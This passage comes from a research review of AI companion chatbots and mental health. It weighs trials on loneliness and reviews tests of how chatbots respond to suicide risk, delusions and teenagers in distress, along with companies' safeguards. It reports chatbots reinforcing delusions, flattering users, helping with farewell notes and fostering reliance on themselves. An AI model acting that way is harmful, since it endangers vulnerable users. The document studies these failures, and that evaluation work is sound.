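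De Freitas suggests that attending to a chatbot's apparent needs may also displace human relationships. Someone who feels responsible for a chatbot that claims to be lonely may have less care to give to relatives and friends. If so, removing the simulated distress would make the chatbot less likely to displace those relationships, even if it stayed just as comforting. Nobody has tested this yet, but De Freitas proposes doing so by measuring users' feelings of responsibility and guilt.

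### Overreliance without visible harm

Nguyen and colleagues looked for overreliance and harm in what people wrote. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 kinds of behaviour linked to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of relational harm. Of the 114 conversations, 72 (63.2%) contained at least one of those behaviours and 12 (10.5%) contained observable harm.

Even if all 12 conversations with harm also contained signs of overreliance, five-sixths of the conversations with such signs showed no harm. The signs are therefore poor evidence of harm on their own, and Nguyen and colleagues think recurring combinations of signs, rather than isolated ones, should prompt action.

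The harms they found also varied greatly in seriousness. Most were painful emotions that arose within the relationship. One user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, and it responded by asking for the user's name. The user angrily told it to pretend to be human for once. Only one conversation showed the chatbot displacing another person. Six showed "dependency", which is a harm in the taxonomy but is close to overreliance, so the two categories are not completely separate.

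However, other users may have been harmed in ways their chats didn't show. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to a chatbot. Many of the records were also too short to reveal gradual change. Among 63 donors whose chats had usable dates, at least half had histories covering only a few hours. The true rate of harm among these users could therefore be higher than 10.5%. People who donate their conversations may also be more or less likely to have been harmed than other users.

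### Therapy chatbots and lives that users say were saved

Some of the most encouraging results come from chatbots built to improve mental health. Tappin describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for treatment, in people with clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms of all three had improved significantly more among those who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list.

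Comparing any treatment with a waiting list can make it look more effective than it is, because people may feel worse when they know help exists but can't get it yet. The trial therefore can't support the suggestion in some of its publicity that Therabot rivals a human therapist. But the comparison is realistic for the many people who wait months for therapy.

De Freitas describes a six-week trial that gave students a companion app designed for well-being. Compared with students who did not get the app, they reported better emotional and general well-being, less loneliness and a stronger sense of connection to their university. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing they had been given something meant to help. Even so, the trial shows that using a companion does not necessarily leave people more cut off from those around them.

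De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of users of the chatbot Replika said it had helped prevent them from dying by suicide. A survey can't establish what would have happened without Replika, and it can't include anyone who died. But these accounts shouldn't be dismissed. Replika has about 2.5 million users, so even if the true share were 0.3%, that would be thousands of people.

These benefits are hard to weigh against the harms because the evidence for each mostly concerns different products and settings. Diel and colleagues point out that reviews of benefits mainly cover chatbots built or adapted for mental health, often under clinical supervision. Much of the reported harm involves people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. Outcomes with Therabot are therefore weak evidence about the safety of confiding in ChatGPT, and vice versa.

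### The main studies compared

| Study | Design | Duration | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Experiments comparing a chatbot with a stranger, YouTube, journaling or no set task | 15 minutes to one week | Brief relief, similar to talking to a stranger, that did not build up |
| Li, Folk and colleagues, in De Freitas | Trial comparing a supportive chatbot with a random human peer | Daily texting | The peer reduced loneliness more |
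| Guingrich and Graziano | Randomised trial of Replika against word games, 183 people | 21 days | No significant overall effect on loneliness or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | Randomised trial of ChatGPT by topic and by text or voice, 981 people | 28 days | No significant effect of topic, text or voice; heavier users had worse outcomes |
| Shi and colleagues | Preferences of people in the same ChatGPT trial | 28 days | Personal conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans |
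| Kirk and colleagues | Randomised trials of warmer and colder chatbots, 3,534 people | One conversation or four weeks | Brief lift in mood and growing attachment, but no detectable benefit to health from warmth |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two surveys of Character.AI users, 1,182 people and then 439 | About one year | Very small indirect links with lower well-being, partly through less time with people |
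| Sahandi and Banks | Survey of 467 people who used AI socially | Single survey | Closer bonds went with a stronger sense of belonging but little difference in loneliness |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Analysis of 114 donated conversations | From hours to months | Signs of overreliance in 63.2%, observable harm in 10.5% |
| Therabot trial, in Tappin | Randomised trial of a therapy chatbot against a waiting list | Four weeks | Greater improvement in depression, anxiety and eating disorder symptoms |
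| Student trial, in De Freitas | Well-being companion compared with no app | Six weeks | Better well-being, less loneliness and more connection to the university |

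## How well do chatbots respond to people in crisis?

Conversations in which someone is thinking of suicide or losing touch with reality are rare, so trials of average users reveal little about them. Researchers instead write or simulate such conversations and score the chatbot's replies. Scores have improved quickly, and the leading models of 2026 rarely encourage suicide. These models do worse when people hint at their distress over a long conversation, mention it while asking for something else, or turn down the first offer of help.

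### How researchers build the tests

In the simplest test, researchers send a chatbot one written question and score the answer. They can repeat the test hundreds of times and put the same questions to every new model. But it covers only people who state their problem in a single message, and many don't do that even with a doctor. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a study of 35 British GP consultations in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss.

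Scripted conversations are closer to ordinary use. Every model receives the same series of user messages, and clinicians or other practitioners decide what a good reply would be. This makes models easy to compare, but the user messages don't change in response to the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot asks how the user is sleeping, the next message may be about something unrelated.

Some tests use simulated users, which can react to the chatbot's replies. A language model plays a person with a given history and level of risk, often for ten to twenty turns, and a second model then scores the transcript against a list of criteria. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test how chatbots respond to suicide risk.

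However, a language model may be poor at simulating a person in crisis. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients' answers, item by item, with those of real people who had the same total score, and found differences that the totals did not show. Simulated conversations are also short. In pilot runs for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), most had converged by around 15 turns, whereas the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 80 messages per conversation and 250 conversations each.

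### What early tests found

In 2025, a team led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation tested ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 30 questions about suicide. Experts had graded the questions from very low to very high risk. The team asked each chatbot every question 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies.

ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones, according to a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* Between those extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between levels of risk. ChatGPT and Claude also answered some questions whose answers could help someone harm themselves.

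Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. The study did not measure whether the replies helped, so Gemini's lower odds were not necessarily a strength. Chatbots can also recommend more care than a person needs. In another study in the review, GPT-4o recommended hospital care for every veteran whose case it assessed, regardless of urgency.

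In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025), Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested whether 29 commercial mental health chatbots would direct people to outside help. They sent each chatbot a series of messages that signalled rising suicidal risk. None responded adequately, though 15 met a relaxed standard.

Pichowicz told Science in Poland that the most common error was a wrong emergency number. Many apps gave American numbers to users who had not said where they were. Even after users named their country, only slightly over half of the apps gave the right local number. A wrong number could be disastrous for someone in danger, but an operator could largely fix the problem with an accurate list.

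Few of these tests compare chatbots with people. In one that does, cited by Peart and colleagues, models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of written cases on average, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists.

### What newer models do better

Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the invented users more lifelike. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that the test scored.

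The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models did. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the remaining failures occur when a model treats someone's situation as a practical task. Recent models still help write stories about suicide when the details suggest the story is about the user, and they sometimes help with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that replies increasingly mix helpful and harmful content. The same reply may urge the user to seek support and then supply the text they asked for. A test that only checked for a helpline number would pass that reply.

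Most researchers test models through the interface for software developers, not the consumer app, which may have extra safeguards. Transluce had special access to both. It found that, apart from banners listing sources of help, the apps were not generally safer than the developer interface.

Models can also recognise distress without acting on it. In a test by the company Scale AI, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google identified users' distress but did not refer them to help in about 35% of conversations, according to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026). The figure is a share of conversations, not of chatbots as the headline suggests.

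### Hints spread over a conversation

Peart and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when signs of distress appear gradually. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend. They then added five remarks, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well", that together suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse.

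All five remarks came in the last message in one version and one at a time, five turns apart, in the other. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. The table shows how often the final reply met their standard.

| Model | All five signs in one message | Signs spread over the conversation |
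|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The lowest figures partly reflect a demanding standard. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested support in 71% of its final replies, but the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. The researchers also scored only the final reply, so a chatbot that suggested help at turn 11 but did not repeat it got no credit.

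Even so, the final message always contained a new sign of distress. Grok 4.3 acknowledged no distress in 57% of its final replies when the signs were spread out, compared with 1% when they appeared together. The support workers' expectations barely changed between the two versions.

Peart and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on explicit crises because a reply to a stated intention is easier to specify, test and defend. Company guidelines may also matter. Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information a user would want, whereas OpenAI tells its models not to override what the user asked for. The experiment can't show whether either explanation is right.

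### When distress is part of a delusion

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots respond differently to the same distress when the user also has a delusion. They created 30 fictional users based on 40 reported cases of chatbot-reinforced delusion. Some believed an AI was conscious or godlike, some were emotionally dependent on one, and others believed they had received a spiritual revelation.

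A language model played each user for 16 turns. The user began with casual conversation, became mildly and then moderately distressed, and in the last four turns also expressed thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. Varying how quickly the distress rose made almost no difference to the average result. Each user also had a matching conversation with the same distress but no delusion.

The choice of model mattered most. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies, while Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%. Three smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, did so in 53% to 61%.

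The smaller models were also less likely to direct users to help when the user had a delusion. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B did so at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the shares were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B were more likely to direct users to help when a delusion was present.

The weaker models could recognise the distress. When the researchers told the models to assess it before replying, every model rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the last four turns, with or without a delusion. But the longer a model had gone along with the delusion, the less likely it was to intervene. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones.

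Telling the four weaker models to assess the user's distress before replying made them less likely to enable harm, but this benefit disappeared when the user was deluded. Telling models to check for a delusion and then plan the reply did reduce how often they confirmed delusions, but this depends on the model recognising the delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged as delusional 62% of messages that showed only distress.

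Far more people use ChatGPT than any of these smaller models. But the four weaker models are free to download, so anyone can build a companion chatbot on one. The test also left out delusions of persecution, which may produce different results.

A chatbot's safeguards do not always weaken over a long conversation. In another study with a simulated delusional user, described by 404 Media, the safer models became more cautious as the chat went on.

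### Tests that pose as teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios on subjects including suicide, abuse, medication and attachment to the chatbot. At key points, the researchers continued the same conversation in different ways, for example with the teenager accepting help in one version and declining it in another.

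The test covered 32,555 conversations. In half of them, the chatbot received an instruction that gave the user's age range and told it to prioritise safety and discourage emotional dependence. Chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without the instruction and 24.9% with it. The scoring was strict, because one failure in any copy of a scenario counted as a failure for the whole scenario. Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%.

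The instruction worked best against behaviour it explicitly discouraged. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies were only partly adequate. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, so telling a chatbot that the user is a teenager does little to help it recognise such signs.

Chatbots also failed more often under pressure from the teenager. Without the instruction, failures on diagnosing mental illness rose by 11.8 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal or safety limit, and failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points when the teenager declined outside help. With the instruction, the rise in failures on emotional dependence was only 1.6 points.

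Some models generate written reasoning before they reply. When that reasoning missed the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but did not plan every step that the criteria required, 58% failed. When it planned every required step, 14% failed.

Chatbots sometimes reasoned that they should skip a step because the teenager had already refused to tell anyone. A human counsellor might also hold back at that point to keep the teenager talking, so some of these failures are debatable. No teenagers checked whether the simulated messages were realistic. The automated judge agreed only moderately with clinicians on the quality of replies (0.66, based on only 58 ratings).

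### How OpenAI scored its own update

In October 2025, OpenAI reported how an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had changed its replies in sensitive conversations. An automated test measured how often the update and the August version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's rules. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Compliant replies, August version | Compliant replies, after the update | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
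|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated scores are compliance rates, whereas the clinicians' figures are percentage reductions in failures. For psychosis, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The same calculation gives reductions of 61% for suicide and self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. The clinicians' figure for suicide is fairly close to the automated one, but their figures for psychosis and emotional reliance are less than half the automated ones.

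Part of the remaining gap may come from the different starting points, since GPT-4o and the August version of GPT-5 probably had different failure rates. The choice of test cases also matters. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so scores can improve much more on them than they would on a broader set of cases.

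The graders also applied different standards. In the automated test, a language model checked replies against OpenAI's detailed policy guides. OpenAI had used the same guides to train the updated model and track its progress, so the model had in effect been trained for the test. Clinicians could object to a reply for reasons the guides did not cover.

A company's own test can show that a new version follows the company's rules more closely than the old one did on the same hard cases, but not that the rules are right or that users are safer. It also can't give the failure rate in everyday use, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI separately estimated that replies that broke its rules in real conversations had fallen by 65% for both psychosis and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but those estimates rely on the same rules. Diel and colleagues note that early independent analyses still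 found risks of harm after the update.

OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies in its standard safety tests for future models. Anthropic reported, according to Peart and colleagues, that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. That 86% can't be compared with OpenAI's 91%, because each company chose its own conversations and standards. Independent tests that give every model the same cases allow a better comparison.

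### Why clinicians disagree about good replies

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people deciding by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2 and agreed poorly. The psychiatrists' clinical approaches differed in whether they prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural context.

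Pichowicz thinks a chatbot should say plainly that it can't help and tell the person to seek professional help immediately. But *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws from the conversation may leave someone feeling dismissed or abandoned, and less likely to seek help. A chatbot could address both concerns by giving the right helpline number and continuing to talk while the person decides whether to call. A test that rewards only refusals would give no credit for continuing the conversation.

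Detailed criteria can help clinicians agree. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that clinicians using the *VERA-MH* criteria had an agreement score of 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70. High agreement shows that clinicians can apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that the criteria are right, because whoever wrote them had already settled many of the disputed choices.

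The trained raters in Aquilina and colleagues' study, who were mostly not clinicians, agreed well on whether a reply confirmed a delusion or directed the user to help (agreement scores of 0.77 and 0.88). They agreed much less on whether it validated or dismissed the user's feelings (0.40 and 0.27). Tests are therefore more reliable for catching clearly dangerous replies than for ranking acceptable ones. None of these tests measures whether real people called the number they were given, or whether the call helped.

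## What can developers change in the model and the product?

In an invented example, a man who has lost his job talks to a chatbot most evenings. On Monday he writes that his family would be better off without him. On Thursday he starts a new conversation and asks for help writing letters for his children to open on future birthdays. His safety depends on how the developer trained the model, software that checks the conversation, and product features that might connect him with another person. Companies have measured how training changes a chatbot's replies, but they have published much less about whether the software and product features get anyone help.

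### Written standards for replies

OpenAI uses policy guides called taxonomies in training and testing. Each describes a type of sensitive conversation and the replies the company does and does not want. Outside clinicians check the definitions and write ideal replies. In one sample exchange, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, states that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a professional or a friend.

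*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) turns clinicians' judgements into rules that software can check. If a message indicates a crisis, the reply must include a recognised resource, such as the American numbers 988 or 911, and not just tell the user to "call a crisis line". If the problem is at least moderately severe, the reply must also suggest a licensed professional. These rules are easy to enforce, but a reply could satisfy both and still be cold or irrelevant.

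*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* describes a test for that kind of failure. The scoring guide rates an abrupt change of subject after someone discloses a crisis as actively harmful. A chatbot that does this fails the whole test, even if it also gives a helpline number.

Training can also help a model recover when a conversation has already gone wrong. Anthropic tested this with real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. It had newer models continue them from partway through. Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 73% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. The test is useful because a chatbot's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones.

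### Less flattery, more disagreement

If the man says his family would be happier without him, a sycophantic reply might treat this as fact. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, the three Claude 4.5 models, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

The Claude 4.5 models did much worse when they had to continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

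Anthropic attributes the differences to a trade-off between warmth and disagreement. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Developers can therefore make a model less sycophantic, but they have to decide how much disagreement users will accept.

*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) reports that Google has also trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to distinguish gently between what a user feels and what is objectively true, but it gives no test results. Anthropic's results are about the model's replies, so they can't show whether users ended up with sounder beliefs or better relationships.

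### Detectors and a change of model

A trained model still misses some warning signs, so companies add a separate detector, or classifier, usually a smaller model that checks the conversation for signs of a particular problem. Anthropic's classifier looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, the Claude app shows a banner with sources of help. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* describes real-time scanning of every user message on the company's companion app, Chai.

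The man's message on Monday is a hard case because it mentions neither death nor suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) lists feeling like a burden among the implicit signs of risk, which are harder to detect than a direct statement. It also says that the strongest predictor is past behaviour, such as an earlier suicide attempt, which most AI systems have no information about.

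Anthropic says in its published protocol that it regularly evaluates its detectors, but the protocol doesn't include how often they miss cases or raise false alarms. There is more public evidence on detecting emotional overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available models could satisfactorily detect 12 of the 14 behaviours in their taxonomy in at least one configuration, though for some behaviours the data came from too few users to be sure of the result. They recommend that operators step up their response gradually.

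A detector can also transfer the conversation to another model. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This may help, since simulated teenagers in the SAFE-Teen test got better replies when a model's reasoning had planned every necessary step. But OpenAI has given no separate figures for the effect of switching models, and some users complained that it interrupted established conversations and took away the model they preferred.

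### Safety summaries

The man's request for birthday letters on Thursday looks like an affectionate project without the context of Monday's conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries to connect the two. These are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. If a later conversation raises a related concern, ChatGPT can use the note to decide how cautious to be. It might then ask the man how he is before helping with the letters, or encourage him to contact someone.

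The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from the general memory that personalises replies. Mental health professionals advised the company on when to create a summary, how much history to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The announcement gives no exact retention period and no information on whether users can read, correct or delete their summaries.

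OpenAI tested the change on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, using simulated high-risk cases spread over several conversations. Safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Other updates, which helped the model connect warning signs within one long conversation, improved safe replies by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

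These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI did not give. If they are relative increases, a gain of 39% would raise a success rate of 50% to about 70%, but a rate of 20% to about 28%. The cases were also deliberately hard, as in OpenAI's 2025 tests, so the gains may not apply to ordinary use.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors. For example, a novelist who had researched a suicidal character might find ChatGPT unexpectedly cautious for some time afterwards. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with summaries and those written without them.

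### Crisis lines, and what happens when the user says no

If the detector flags the man's message, he will probably see a way to contact a helpline. Gemini users can call, text or chat with a helpline in a single touch, and Google says the option stays available for the rest of the conversation. Claude's banner uses a directory of services in more than 170 countries, which should reduce the problem of apps giving users another country's number.

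Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss the banner, which hides it for about two hours. The company would rather show the banner unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it. The banner also links to a tool from the non-profit Koko for making a safety plan, which is a short list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact. Anthropic does not send users' conversations to Koko or to the helplines.

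Only a minority of people who saw a crisis line while searching online about suicide went on to call it, according to research cited by Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. They tested what 17 chatbots do when a user refuses help. In each of 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times.

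Every conversation included a referral, 99.7% of them in the first reply, but the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. In all five product lines with two versions in the test, the newer version stopped sooner.

Whether a chatbot keeps referring the user to outside help is, on its own, a poor measure of care. The Claude models rarely mentioned outside help again but kept asking whether the user was safe. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but once the user had changed the subject, it rarely asked about safety. Chatbots that stopped referring users sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could deepen the user's reliance on them.

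Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help included a question about what was stopping them. Suicide prevention courses for the general public teach people to ask this. A user might fear that a helpline will send the police, or might have called one before and waited an hour. A chatbot that knew the reason could suggest something else, such as texting a brother. Nobody has tested whether this would lead more users to get help. Nepal and colleagues tested the developer interface, not the consumer apps.

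### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

When a problem is rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong more often than it is right. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. For a million users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
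|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Users without signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,629 people the detector flags, 630 have the signs, so about 39% of flags are correct. The detector wrongly flags only a tiny share of people without signs, but there are more than 1,400 such people for every person with signs. At OpenAI's higher estimate for possible suicidal planning, 0.15%, about 57% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

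With 800 million weekly users, the detector in the table would raise about 1.3 million flags a week. If a person spent five minutes checking each one, the company would need roughly 2,700 full-time reviewers.

A stricter detector wrongly flags fewer users but usually misses more of those who are affected. If it flagged only 0.01% of unaffected users and caught 60% of affected ones, 81% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 280 of the 700 affected users instead of 70.

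How accurate a flag needs to be depends on what the company does with it. A detector that is right 39% of the time is good enough for showing a banner, which wastes a few seconds of a wrongly flagged user's time, but much too unreliable for sending an automatic message to a relative or calling the police.

### Alerts to family and police

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name someone whom the company may alert. A man could choose his brother, for example, who would have a week to accept. If a detector later found signs of serious risk, ChatGPT would tell the man that it might notify his brother and suggest ways to start a conversation with him. Trained staff would then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agreed that the risk was serious, his brother would receive a short message that mentioned self-harm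 in general terms and asked him to check in. The message would not include any of the chat.

Human review can make alerts much more accurate. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of the correct flags in the table and 5% of the false ones. They would send 567 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so 92% of the alerts would be correct. But the detector and reviewers together would miss 133 of the 700 people, and the reviewers would have read the private conversations of 999 people who showed no signs of the problem.

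This review takes time and many staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages on ChatGPT. One woman who had done such work felt as if she were reading people's diaries. Users who learn that staff may read their chats might stop confiding in the chatbot, including some who have confided in nobody else.

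OpenAI has not reported how many Trusted Contact alerts were correct or whether they helped. The feature protects only people who set it up in advance. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, warns that someone in crisis may find it difficult to set up. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, describes a report that the similar alerts for parents have missed warnings.

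The police can reach someone when no relative can, but their visit can also do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being detained in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Even a correct flag is a weak predictor of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

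Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced that the company was building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. Meta already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year. It did not report how many of those people were in danger or what happened to them.

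OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The figure comes from an announcement about violence, so it should not be read as a count of suicide interventions. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Until companies report how often their alerts are right and what happens after them, the case for calling the police is strongest when a person has reviewed the conversation and the danger seems immediate.

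### Breaks, memory and ending the conversation

Other product changes are meant to keep people from reaching a crisis. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break during a long session, and Character.AI announced in 2024 that it would notify users after an hour on the app. Neither company has shown that these reminders lead people to stop, sleep more or feel better. The evidence is better for removing manipulative replies to users who say goodbye. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed much longer after such replies than after a plain farewell.

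Developers could also limit memory, because personal information makes replies more agreeable. A chatbot might, for instance, ignore what it knows about a user when they ask who was right in a quarrel. But a chatbot that remembers nothing can't connect warning signs from separate conversations. A company could therefore limit ordinary memory but keep a few notes about serious risk, like OpenAI's safety summaries. Nobody has yet shown that either less memory or fewer notifications reduces emotional overreliance. An operator could test both fairly easily by varying them at random across users and comparing how those users fare months later.

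The most drastic measure is to let the chatbot end the conversation. Anthropic gave some Claude models this ability in 2025, for rare cases of persistent abuse. ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* reports that the aim was to protect the model's well-being, in case it has any. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

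Ending the conversation would be a bad response to the man in the example because it would abandon him in a crisis, as Saltz and Leibowicz also warn. After consulting more than 75 clinicians, Meta is training its chatbot to acknowledge teenagers' feelings when it refers them to help, and not to close the subject too abruptly. These judgements from clinical experience are reasonable, but researchers have not measured how often abrupt redirection alarms people or puts them off seeking help.

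### How five companies compare

The table summarises the main measures for users in distress that the companies had announced by late 2026. Meta's *Suicide prevention* sets out the company's rules for users of all ages. Australia's eSafety Commissioner describes Character.AI's restrictions on minors and its reports for parents.

| Company | Model's replies | Detection and routes to help | Alerts to other people |
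|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training against written taxonomies; safety summaries | Detectors, routing to other models, helplines, break reminders | Trusted contacts for adults, alerts to parents, some police referrals |
| Anthropic | Training and standing instructions; tests for sycophancy | Separate detector, crisis banner, safety-plan tool | None announced |
| Google | Training against reinforcing false beliefs | One-touch access to a crisis line | None announced |
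| Meta | Training to recognise risk and refer users to help | Helplines; a dedicated detector for teenagers' chats | Alerts to supervising parents; emergency-service alerts in development |
| Character.AI | Restrictions on teenagers' chats, then an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Crisis line for self-harm; notice after an hour | Activity reports for parents, but no crisis alerts announced |

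OpenAI and Meta have gone furthest in involving people other than the user, while Anthropic and Google mainly show users where to find help and let them decide whether to seek it. Leaving the decision to the user protects privacy better and reduces the harm from false alarms, but it doesn't help a user who dismisses the offer.

A company's list of safeguards is also a poor guide to how its chatbot behaves. Common Sense Media found that Claude provided crisis resources when users showed signs of an emergency, but often misjudged when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. The Consumer Federation of America's *No License Required* (2026) tested five of the most popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI and found weak guardrails, sycophancy and insufficient privacy protection.

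### When the safeguard takes the companion away

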